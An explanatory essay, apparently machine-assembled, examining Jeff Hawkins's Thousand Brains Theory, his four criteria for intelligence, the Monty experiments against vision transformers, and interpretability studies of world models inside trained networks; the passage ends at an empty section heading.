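# Jeff Hawkins's case that deep learning and large language models are not intelligent

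## Hawkins's theory of the brain and his four criteria for intelligence

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and brain theorist who argues that today's artificial intelligence is not intelligent, and that its underlying technology will not lead to machines with the general intelligence of people. He co-founded two handheld-computer companies, Palm and Handspring, and designed the PalmPilot organiser and the Treo, one of the first smartphones. He published *On Intelligence* with Sandra Blakeslee in 2004, and a year later founded Numenta, a small private company, to reverse-engineer the part of the brain he holds responsible for thought. His second book, *A Thousand Brains* (2021), presents his theory and its consequences for AI. Since 2024 a non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, has been turning the theory into open-source software called Monty.

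Hawkins objects to deep networks, which are programs with many layers of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. To train the network, developers show it examples, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a deep network trained to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many people in the industry expect this method, with more data and bigger computers, to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and do a wide range of things. Hawkins adds conditions on how such a machine must work inside.

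Hawkins claims that deep networks are not intelligent by his definition, that their abilities will stay limited however large they grow, and that only machines built on the brain's principles will reach general intelligence. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. His view that intelligent machines pose no existential threat does not depend on LLMs being unintelligent.

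### A finger on a coffee cup

Hawkins locates intelligence in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is about the size of a large dinner napkin and about 2.5 millimetres thick, and it fills about 70 per cent of the brain's volume. He builds on an idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the regions for seeing, hearing, touch and language have strikingly similar circuitry. Mountcastle proposed that they all run the same basic process and differ mainly in their input. On this view, the repeated unit is the cortical column, a piece of neocortex about a millimetre across. Hawkins counts about 150,000 of them in a human brain. He relies on Mountcastle's proposal to carry conclusions from one ability to another. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins (2017) told an audience at MIT that whatever a column does must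 apply to everything the neocortex does, including language and science.

For example, a column might receive signals from the tip of one finger as the finger explores a coffee cup. If the finger touched an unexpected sharp edge, the person would notice at once. Hawkins infers that the brain had already predicted what the finger would feel, since without a prediction the edge could not be surprising. He thinks the brain makes such predictions constantly, and mostly without awareness, for every patch of skin and every movement of the eyes.

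When a finger lifts off the side of a cup and moves a few centimetres, it may land on the rim, the handle or nothing. The brain cannot predict which from the feel of smooth china alone, because the cup feels much the same in many places. It also needs to know where the finger is and how it is moving. The location must be relative to the cup rather than the body, since the cup can stand anywhere on the table with its handle pointing in any direction. Hawkins calls this kind of coordinate system a reference frame. Knowledge has a location in it, as towns do on the grid of a map.

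Neuroscientists already knew of brain cells that could supply one. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that together form a regular triangular lattice. As the animal walks, its brain uses an internal copy of its movement commands to update which grid cells are active. This process, called path integration, works even in the dark. A group of grid cells with the same spacing cannot give a unique position, because its pattern repeats like floor tiles, but several groups with different spacings can. If one group distinguishes 20 positions before it repeats, ten groups together distinguish about 20<sup>10</sup>, or ten trillion.

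Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* that every column has cells that work like grid cells, except that they track the finger's location on the cup instead of the animal's location in the room. The column stores each sensation with the location where it occurred, and these pairs form its model of the cup. To recognize an object, the column compares new sensations and their locations with the pairs it has stored. A smooth curve could belong to a cup, a bowl or a bottle. If the finger moves up and meets a wide rim, the column can rule out the bottle, and if it then finds a handle, the column can identify the cup.

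A person who grasps the cup with a whole hand does not need that series of moves. The five fingertips send input to different columns, each with its own model of the cup and its own short list of what the object might be. Long-range connections between columns strengthen the candidates that fit the input to all the columns and suppress the rest. Hawkins calls this voting, and columns for sight can vote along with columns for touch. The Thousand Brains Theory is named for the brain's thousands of models of the same cup, and the single cup a person consciously experiences is the outcome of the vote.

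Objects also contain other objects. Someone who already knows a logo doesn't have to relearn it to learn a cup that carries it. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, proposed that one column represents the logo, a column in a higher region represents the cup, and connections between them link the two models location by location. That would explain why people have no trouble with a logo that bends in the middle. The theory's developers had not yet tested this part in a computer model.

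### What neuroscience supports

The evidence is good for some of these steps and thin for others. The neocortex does contain repeated circuitry, though the repetition is not perfect. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), a review of many species, lists column-like modules across mammals, including the "barrels" of rodents, each of which responds mainly to one whisker. It is much less certain that the column is a working unit. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe critics who regard it as a structure without a function, and others who want to retire or replace the concept. Some of this criticism is compatible with Hawkins's theory, because the 2019 paper by Hawkins and colleagues treats the column as a convenient name for a small area with all the cell types in it, not as something with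 a physical boundary. But the theory does depend on the disputed claim that a common circuit does the same job everywhere.

The role of movement has firmer support. Signals about movement reach even the first visual region of the neocortex, and as far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement. Both facts are hard to explain if perception is purely passive.

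Reports of grid cells in the neocortex conflict. In *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* (2021), Long and Zhang reported place cells and grid cells in the touch region of foraging rats' brains. But *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024) states that nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents. Even if Long and Zhang are right, their cells tracked where the rat was, whereas Hawkins's theory needs cells that track where a whisker or fingertip is on an object. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, a 2022 paper that Long and Zhang co-wrote, leaves open whether the cells respond to anything like that. The nearest match so far is from Yu and colleagues (2025), who found grid-like activity in people's parietal cortex that encoded the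 positions of coloured circles within a larger object.

One such result in one region is far from showing that all 150,000 columns have reference frames. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no conclusive evidence" that they do. Hawkins made a less guarded and less reliable claim in early 2025 on The Jim Rutt Show, in *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, when he said that researchers had found equivalents of grid and place cells everywhere they had looked in the neocortex.

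For a dispute about LLMs, the theory's most important gap is in how it applies to abstract thought. It offers the least detail on language and mathematics, the areas where LLMs do their work. When the host of the same programme asked how a geometric system could handle something like the syntax of language, Hawkins himself raised the harder cases of democracy and mathematics, and admitted that he and his colleagues had only "parts of the answer". He suggested that history can use a frame of places or of dates. In mathematics, concepts can be locations, and an operation that turns one expression into another can be a movement between them. Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, added that grammar concerns where words stand relative to one another, and that words get their meaning through links to models learned by sight, hearing and touch. Some indirect evidence supports them, such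 as grid-like brain signals in people reasoning about a social hierarchy. But Hawkins's main reason for confidence is still Mountcastle's argument that the brain regions that handle abstract matters look like the regions that handle touch, so they must store knowledge the same way.

### The four criteria

In the book's eighth chapter, "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", Hawkins uses the theory to set four requirements for an intelligent machine: it must learn continuously, learn via movement, have many models, and store its knowledge in reference frames. He calls these a minimum. In his view, a machine need not copy nerve cells and may meet each requirement by means quite unlike the brain's.

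Continuous learning comes first because the world keeps changing, and no training beforehand can cover everything a machine will meet. A deep network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same weights, so training it on something new can destroy what it learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by training on all the examples mixed together, then leaving the weights fixed while people use the system. Clay points out that a creature moving through the world cannot shuffle its experience in this way, since what it does now determines what it senses next. Hawkins's explanation of how brains avoid this forgetting starts with the single neuron. A typical neuron in the neocortex has between 5,000 and 30,000 connections, or synapses, most of them on long branches called dendrites. In his model, about 15 synapses that lie close together and become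 active at once can put the cell into a state of readiness, which serves as a prediction, and one cell can recognise hundreds of such patterns. Learning grows new synapses on one branch and leaves the other branches unchanged, so old knowledge survives.

Hawkins argues that learning requires movement because no sensor takes in the whole of anything at once. A person learns a new house by walking from room to room and opening doors, and a new app by tapping things and seeing what changes. Moving also tests what has been learned, because a wrong prediction shows that the model needs correcting. Vision researchers used to tell Hawkins that people can recognise a picture that flashes up too briefly for the eyes to move. He answers that they learned the models through earlier movement, and that many columns voting together can then recognise in an instant what a single column would need several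 glances to recognise. Movement in his sense doesn't require a body, and includes following links through the internet and working through a piece of mathematics. This broad definition makes the criterion more plausible for machines but also easier to meet. A program that searches the web, tries an action and learns from the result could fairly be said to move in this sense.

Hawkins argues that using many models makes a system flexible. A designer who gives each sensor its own modelling unit can combine cameras, touch sensors and radar without redesigning the whole system, and voting keeps recognition fast and reliable when the input is noisy. But Hawkins's own remarks make this look like the weakest of his four requirements for intelligence. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that one column, or perhaps a couple arranged in a hierarchy, could do everything needed to work out the use of an unfamiliar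 object. Clay described the benefit of extra units mainly as speed. If so, a machine with one good model would be slower and less adaptable than a brain, but it is hard to see why it would not be intelligent.

Reference frames matter most to Hawkins. A model of the world has to include the shapes of things, where they are relative to each other and how they change when someone acts on them, and he thinks only a reference frame, a system of locations, can hold this information. The brain can then plan a route through the frame before taking it. He also hypothesizes that thinking is a kind of movement, in which the brain visits a series of locations and retrieves what it has stored at each. A software developer's review, *Thoughts on Hawkins’ “A Thousand Brains”* (2024), proposes testing this by checking whether the time people take to judge different chess moves reflects such movement.

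### The argument against deep networks

With the criteria in place, the central argument is short:

1. To know something is to have a learned model of the world, which represents how things are arranged and how they behave.
2. Models of that kind need reference frames.
3. Deep networks have no reference frames and rely instead on statistical regularities in very large amounts of data.
4. So deep networks lack knowledge, and more data and bigger networks of the same kind will not produce AGI.

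Premise 1 is close to a definition of intelligence. In a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, Hawkins described intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and said that having a more sophisticated model makes one smarter. Many critics of his conclusion would agree with this premise.

Premise 2 is well supported for touch, where the coffee cup example makes it hard to see how the brain could do without locations. Extending it to all knowledge depends on the neocortex being uniform and on Hawkins's account of abstract concepts, which is unfinished. Premise 3 is true in the sense that engineers don't build a coordinate system into an LLM. But training might still produce one, and researchers can look inside a trained network to find out.

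If Hawkins's premises hold, deep networks lack knowledge as he defines it. His prediction that they will also reach a limit depends on the further assumption that statistics cannot substitute for a structured model on the tasks people care about. A system could prove theorems or write software without meeting his definition, or meet it and be poor at both.

### From brains to machines

In a November 2024 essay in Fast Company Middle East, *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*, Hawkins explained that he starts with the brain because it is the only thing everyone agrees is intelligent. That justifies studying brains, but it doesn't establish that their features are necessary for intelligence, because we cannot tell from a single working design which parts an engineer could leave out or replace. Even a sympathetic 2022 review on steve.blog criticizes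 the book's treatment of machines for "overgeneralizations anchored on our biology."

The coffee cup example gives Hawkins a better argument, one that does not depend on biology. Anything that predicts what a moving sensor will detect, whether it is made of cells or silicon, must somehow keep track of location. But this shows only that the machine must have information about location in some usable form, not that it needs grid-like cells, a separate frame in each of many units, or any particular method of learning. If "reference frame" means any internal arrangement that does the job of coordinates, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 becomes an open question about what networks learn. If it means something close to the brain's own mechanism, premise 3 is secure, but premise 2 loses most of its support.

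The same difficulty arises with crows, which use tools, and octopuses, which solve problems, because neither has a neocortex. In a blog review of Hawkins's book, also titled *A Thousand Brains*, Pedersen (2025) argues that Hawkins concentrates too much on mammals, and that the essentials of intelligence are more likely to be whatever such distantly related brains have in common. Pedersen adds that crows and octopuses have their own columnar brain structures, which would support Hawkins's theory, but offers no evidence that they do.

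Hawkins's best reply is that intelligence requires reference frames but not a neocortex. His theory explains how mammals came to be intelligent, but his criteria describe functions that another kind of brain might perform with other tissue. A crow that remembers where it hid its food surely represents locations somehow. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar allowance in the 2025 paper, where they write that their main conjectures would survive even if the neocortex had no grid-like cells, because it might build its reference frames by another mechanism. The reply is reasonable, but if evolution can produce reference frames in several ways, Hawkins needs a separate argument that training a deep network cannot produce them too.

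For two decades, Hawkins has rejected the objection that intelligence depends only on what a system can do, not on how it works internally. According to Montana State University course notes on *On Intelligence*, his position in 2004 was that understanding is internal and behaviour cannot measure it. In *A Thousand Brains* he compares two toasters, one containing a general-purpose computer and the other only a simple dedicated circuit. Both make the same toast, so someone has to open the case to learn which one has the computer. He argues that a machine may likewise match a person at a task without having what makes the person intelligent.

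The comparison is a good objection to inferring general intelligence from success at one task, but a weaker objection to inferring it from success on a broad test. Unlike a dedicated circuit, a general-purpose computer can run other programs, so a person who could give both toasters new instructions would soon be able to tell them apart. The more varied and unfamiliar the tasks a machine can handle, the less reason there is to suspect that it holds only a dedicated circuit.

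Hawkins can answer that every test is finite, and that a machine trained on enough data may pass many tests and still fail at the next new task. In the Fast Company Middle East essay, he argues that looking inside a system is useful in practice because how it learns and represents the world shows what it will be able to do in future, and why it fails when it does. This is a stronger position than simply saying that behaviour proves nothing. But it makes the inner workings important because of their effects on behaviour, so it commits him to predictions that machines' behaviour could disprove.

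## Experiments comparing Hawkins's kind of machine with deep networks

Hawkins's criteria lead to the testable prediction that a machine which learns by moving and stores its knowledge in reference frames should need few examples and should be able to learn new things without losing old ones. The Thousand Brains Project described the design of such a machine, Monty, in 2024. The project first measured Monty's performance in July 2025, when Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, including Hawkins, tested it on household objects and compared it with deep networks (*Thousand-Brains Systems*, 2025).

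### How Monty learns and recognises a mug

Monty has three kinds of component. A sensor module turns raw input into a standard message, a learning module, which corresponds to a cortical column, builds models of objects and recognises them, and a motor system moves the sensor. The 2025 experiments ran in a simulator, and the sensor was a camera that measured colour and depth in one small patch of the object at a time.

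Suppose Monty is learning a mug. The sensor module takes the point at the centre of the patch, works out where it is, which way the surface faces and how it curves, and records its colour. The learning module sets up an empty three-dimensional coordinate system for the mug and stores this information at a location in it. When the camera turns to another part of the mug, the learning module calculates how far the sensed point has moved, adds that movement to the previous location, and stores the new information at the new location. After many such steps, the model of the mug is a cloud of points, each with a surface orientation and other features.

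During learning, the experimenters give Monty each object's identity and rotation. When Monty later senses a mug from another side, it can therefore rotate the new observations into the coordinate system of its existing mug model and add them to that model.

Recognition is harder, because Monty has to infer the object, its rotation and where on it the sensor is pointing. It starts with thousands of hypotheses, each combining an object, a rotation and a location, and keeps an evidence score for each. Monty doesn't have to try every rotation, because if the sensor is at a particular stored point on a mug's handle, only a few rotations of the mug would make the surface there face and curve in the sensed directions. If S is the sensed orientation of the surface and P is the stored one, the rotation of the mug is R = SP<sup>−1</sup>. Monty can therefore recognise an object at angles that were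 not in its training.

The sensed point then moves by some amount v. The same movement leads to different places on the mug depending on how the mug is turned, so the module updates the location in each hypothesis separately:

new location = old location + R<sup>−1</sup>v

Monty compares what it senses with the points stored near the new location. A surface that faces or curves the wrong way lowers the score. A matching colour raises the score, but a wrong colour doesn't lower it, because the designers wanted Monty to rely on shape. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin, or gives its best guess after a maximum number of steps, such as 500.

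Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, the learning module lays one model over the other and finds the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can. That point is on the handle, so the motor system sends the sensor there.

Several learning modules can also vote. If one module's leading hypothesis puts its sensor on the rim of the mug, it can use the distance and direction to a second sensor to calculate where on the mug the second sensor should be. The second module then raises the scores of its own hypotheses that agree. In the experiments, adding modules reduced the number of steps and left accuracy about the same. This fits Clay's remark that extra units mainly add speed, and is further reason to doubt that intelligence requires many models.

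### Recognition with noise, new angles and false colours

The study used the YCB set of 77 common household objects. Monty learned each one from 14 angles, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Leadholm and colleagues then made recognition progressively harder:

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Same angles as in training | 98.6% | 0° |
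| Noise in the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new angles | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new angles and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would be right 1.3 per cent of the time. The noise included random errors in location with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and Monty had not been trained with noise. The orientation errors cover only the trials in which Monty identified the right object. When Monty could not tell several orientations apart, Leadholm and colleagues counted the one closest to the truth. That is reasonable for a bowl, which looks the same as it turns, but it would understate Monty's errors if Monty treated objects as symmetrical too readily. They checked for this by overlaying the rotated models, and found that they matched closely.

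The blue condition shows how much Monty can do with shape alone, whereas deep networks that classify images tend to rely heavily on texture. Part of this robustness comes from the rule that a wrong colour never counts against a hypothesis. All five conditions used the same 77 objects Monty had learned, so the study did not test whether it could identify an unfamiliar mug as a mug. There was slight evidence that it could, because when the researchers compared the evidence scores for ten objects, these fell into groups that a person would call cutlery, boxes and cups.

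Choosing informative movements helped only a little. With a version of the sensor that followed surfaces like a fingertip, it raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The sensor's simpler built-in rule of following edges and curves had already provided most of the benefit.

### Learning from a few views

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. They took one that other researchers had pretrained on 14 million labelled images and trained it further on the YCB objects. They trained another from random weights. Both received images of the whole object in colour and depth. To keep the comparison even, the researchers fixed Monty's camera in one place, so that it saw only one side of an object at each angle, and turned off its ability to choose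 informative movements. They tested all the systems on five new angles per object.

After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50 per cent correctly and the transformer trained from scratch about 30 per cent. After eight views of each, or roughly 600 training examples in all, Monty reached 88 per cent. The transformer trained from scratch was still well behind, even after 75 passes through its training images. When it was trained on each image only once, as Monty was, it never did much better than chance. The pretrained transformer learned to name the objects from about as few views as Monty, but it was much worse at estimating their orientation. With fewer than 32 views per object, the researchers often could not find any training settings that improved its orientation estimates. Monty's estimates were also imprecise, with an average error of 46 degrees after eight views.

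Hawkins's prediction about data therefore clearly holds when the comparison is with a network trained from scratch. When the comparison is with the pretrained network, it depends on whether the pretraining images count as data. That network needed 14 million images before it was trained on any YCB objects, but developers have to pretrain it only once, and it could then learn to name new objects quickly. A person who picks up an unfamiliar mug also brings years of experience with other things.

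Hawkins can point out that all this experience did not help the network much with orientation. The likely reason is that Monty's designers had given it three-dimensional coordinates, rules for rotating them and the direction of the surface at every point. The transformer had to learn the equivalent from images, and its pretraining had not included depth. The result is good evidence that a built-in reference frame reduces the data a system needs for tasks involving solid objects in space. But the study did not include any of the deep networks designed to take three-dimensional points as input. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Monty did better because of Hawkins's principles as a whole or because it had the right geometry from the start.

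### Learning one object after another

To test for forgetting, the researchers taught Monty and the pretrained transformer the 77 objects one at a time, without returning to earlier ones. After each new object, they tested both systems on everything learned so far. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, as it learned more similar objects and began to confuse them. The transformer showed catastrophic forgetting, even though the researchers limited this by stopping each round of training once the transformer reached 90 per cent accuracy on the new object.

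When Monty learns a fork, it adds points to its model of the fork without changing its model of the mug. The transformer uses the same roughly 86 million weights for every object, so training it on the fork also changes weights it uses to recognize the mug. Showing one object at a time makes this worse, because while every example is a fork, the network can reduce its error by labeling everything "fork", and there are no mug examples to correct it.

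Leadholm and colleagues defend this severe test as realistic, because an animal learning about edible fruits rarely finds all of them side by side. But they don't report testing standard remedies such as replay, in which developers mix stored examples of old objects into the new training. A developer could also freeze the pretrained weights and store a list of the network's outputs for each object, much as Monty stores points. Learning the fork would then leave the entry for the mug intact. The experiment is strong evidence against ordinary training as a way to learn continuously, but much weaker evidence that no system containing a deep network can do so.

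Monty adds storage for each new object, and this alone might explain why it avoids forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues respond that Monty had only about 4 million stored values after learning all 77 objects, far fewer than the transformer's weights, and that an earlier model with reference frames and a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting. That is a good answer about size, but Monty was also given labels that identified which model to extend. Without them, it would first have to determine whether an object was new, and a mistake could add points from the fork to its model of a spoon. Monty's design allows for learning without labels, but the study did not test it.

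### Computation

Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations for training than the pretrained transformer. Almost all of the transformer's operations came from pretraining, which went through the 14 million images 90 times and produced a network that developers can reuse for other tasks. The study's estimation method implies that the further training on YCB objects alone took about 11,000 times as many operations as Monty's training, and that training the transformer from scratch took about 34,000 times as many.

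Monty also compared well on the computation needed to recognise an object. However, that computation grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, because each object adds its own hypotheses. This is manageable with 77 objects but would be a serious problem with a hundred thousand. The researchers hope to slow the growth by merging models and reusing the parts that objects share. A low operation count also does not guarantee speed. In April 2025, skj9865, an outside user of the software, wrote in *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty* that they wanted it to recognise the YCB objects at least 10 to 20 times faster.

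### The limits of the test

Monty's builders chose the task, and it suits their machine. The objects were rigid, stood alone and could be recognised by shape and surface. Leadholm and colleagues say they did not set out to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems. Their experiments did not test whether reference frames are useful for language, mathematics or planning. Hawkins's case for those uses still depends on his argument that the neocortex works the same way everywhere.

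The results are also weak evidence about the brain. Monty uses ordinary x, y and z coordinates instead of simulated grid cells, and it updates its hypotheses much as a particle filter does. Roboticists already used particle filters to locate a robot on a map, and Leadholm and colleagues cite a 2014 robot that used one to recognise objects. An engineer could therefore have developed much of Monty's method without studying the neocortex.

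The comparison with transformers tests reference frames and local storage more than it tests learning through movement. Monty's camera could turn but not travel around the object, so a single wide depth image from the same spot would have contained all the surface points that the camera visited one by one.

### Monty since the study

In early 2025, the team said that Monty mainly sensed things, did not yet manipulate them and had no models of how objects behave. In the project forum thread *Help with space and poses*, DanML remarked that Monty looked more like a framework for recognising objects, and a project researcher agreed that this was its current aim.

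The Thousand Brains Project has since proposed a way for Monty to model how objects behave. *Object Behaviors* describes a second reference frame in each learning module, which would store changes at locations instead of fixed features. It could record how the top of a stapler swings open, for example. Because this record would be separate from the model of the stapler, Monty could recognise the same movement on a new object. When the team wrote the proposal, it had implemented only the models of unchanging objects.

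Work on objects that contain other objects, such as a cup with a logo, has gone further. In September 2025, the team was still discussing how to test this ability, in a meeting published as the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/09* (2025). By April 2026, Clay had reported improvements to it in a quarterly review, the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026). The review also covers a sensor module for two-dimensional input and a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a simulator of physical forces and contact that could help teach Monty to handle objects. The team has also tried Monty on medical ultrasound, and invites outsiders to help improve its performance in the Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound*. These are steps towards a more general machine, but the project's announcements of them give no accuracy figures to compare with those of the 2025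 study.

There is no known independent replication of that study, although its code is public. Outside users have informally tested Monty on other material. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026) mentions, for example, tests on handwritten characters at different angles.

In *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, the independent researcher Bose (2026) criticises Monty for ignoring the order in which it senses features. In Bose's example, a finger that moves from a smooth surface across a curved junction to a sharp edge collects the same total evidence as one that moves the other way. Bose proposes representing features by the order in which artificial neurons fire. On synthetic objects with the same features in different arrangements, this method was right every time, while adding up the features did no better than chance.

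But Monty also checks each feature against a location, which should already distinguish such objects, and a mug is the same mug whichever direction a finger moves across it. Bose has left a trial on the YCB objects for future work. The criticism applies better to the behaviours that the team wants Monty to learn, since a stapler passes through the same positions when it opens and closes, but in a different order.

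## What researchers find inside trained networks

Hawkins expects researchers to find nothing equivalent to a reference frame inside a deep network. They have now examined many networks, most of which, unlike Monty, had no built-in coordinate system.

### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for thousands of texts and train a second, much simpler program, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as the latitude of the city each text mentions. If the probe predicts well on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

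Finding a fact in a network's activations with a probe is weak evidence that the network has a model of anything. A powerful probe may compute the fact from raw material in the activations. Researchers can check for this by running the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The network may also not use the information, just as the warmth of a computer's case shows how hard the processor is working but plays no part in the calculation. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether its output changes to match.

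### A board position in a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as ChatGPT on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3". The network received no board or rules, and nothing in the input indicated that E3 is next to E4. Its only task was to predict a legal next move.

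After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never encountered was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a weight and add the results, were wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes were wrong for only 1.7 per cent in the network's seventh layer, against about 26 per cent in an untrained network. This large gap means that the probes' accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned in training.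 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that linear probes also succeed if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a black disc there and the other squares unchanged. They had to repeat this in each of the later layers, because the network otherwise restored the original disc from information about earlier moves. If the network was using the board, its predictions should now have fitted the altered position. Over 1,000 positions, they differed from the correct list of legal moves by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. The method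 worked equally well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so the network was not relying on familiar positions.

This is strong evidence that training on sequences alone can produce a model that the network uses. It is weaker evidence of a reference frame. The network tracks what is on each square, but it could treat the squares as 60 separate labels, with a learned list of which ones form lines. Li and colleagues plotted the part of the probe that corresponds to each square, and the result looked somewhat like the board's grid, but this is only a hint that the network arranges squares in space.

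### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for literal maps in Llama-2, a family of LLMs. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City. Probes also predicted dates, scoring 0.89 for the release of songs, books and films and 0.84 for the deaths of historical figures. Llama-2 therefore has something like both frames that Hawkins suggested for history.

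Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that the model might record only which country a place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. To test this, they trained probes with one whole country missing at a time. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the geometry comes from the model rather than the probe. They also found single units whose activity follows location or date, and used basic interventions to check that the model relies on them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses their data to describe curved structures for place and time in the smallest Llama-2 model.

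Nothing moves through a map of this kind. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, worked out how a transformer could update a position after each movement, as grid cells do. Transformers are the deep networks behind most LLMs. Their central step, attention, compares the current item in a sequence with earlier items and draws information from the best matches. Because attention by itself ignores order, designers add a code for each item's place in the sequence, which normally works like a page number. Whittington and colleagues replaced it with a code that depends on the last action:

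new code = σ(old code × W<sub>a</sub>)

W<sub>a</sub> is a table of weights that the network learns for each action *a*, such as a step north, and σ is a simple fixed function. They also made attention match items by this code alone. They trained the network to predict what it would sense next as it moved through many grid-shaped environments. A step north, then east, south and west leads back to the start. A network that has learned this can predict what it will find after the last step, even if it has never taken that step before.

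After training, some units in the code were active at regularly spaced locations, like grid cells. Whittington and colleagues showed mathematically that memory retrieval in an existing model of the hippocampus is almost the same calculation as attention. So the transformer architecture doesn't rule out a grid-like reference frame. But the researchers built in the rule that the code must change with each action. An ordinary LLM has no such rule and would have to learn a substitute.

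### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that good performance and a successful probe can be misleading. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One was trained on shortest routes, and 97 per cent of the routes it produced for new journeys were the shortest possible. A probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

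Two journeys at the same intersection with the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways. On a test of whether the networks' outputs reflected this, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and a network trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the wandering network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a far better map, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

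The shortest-route network also coped badly with detours. When each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by the legal move the network ranked lowest, only 6 per cent of its journeys stayed valid. The wandering network coped easily at that rate, but only about half of its journeys stayed valid when the chance was 75 per cent. Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in LLMs of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but scored 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

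In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the wandering network's activations and found an accurate map after all. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's true intersection with that of an intersection beside the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network's next move led to the destination from the false position. With patterns for random intersections, this happened 8 per cent of the time. They also found a ring-shaped pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. Fixing it at north made the taxi head north. Removing it left the moves legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant places.

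Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to crowding. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. When a journey is already long but still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the pattern for the true intersection weakens and another can take over. The network then predicts a move that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent. The explanation is convincing, although 28 per cent of journeys with detours still fail.

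But this defence applies only to the network trained on wandering. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 13 per cent of intersections, so the original criticism stands. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found the same contrast in small transformers that learned to move around grids. The one trained on random exploration combined its past moves into a self-sufficient coordinate system by its middle layers, while those trained to reach goals kept depending on the list of past directions. Hawkins could welcome the finding that networks learn a better map from exploration than from efficient travel, although these networks learned from records of wandering and did not choose where to go.

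### Orbits without gravity

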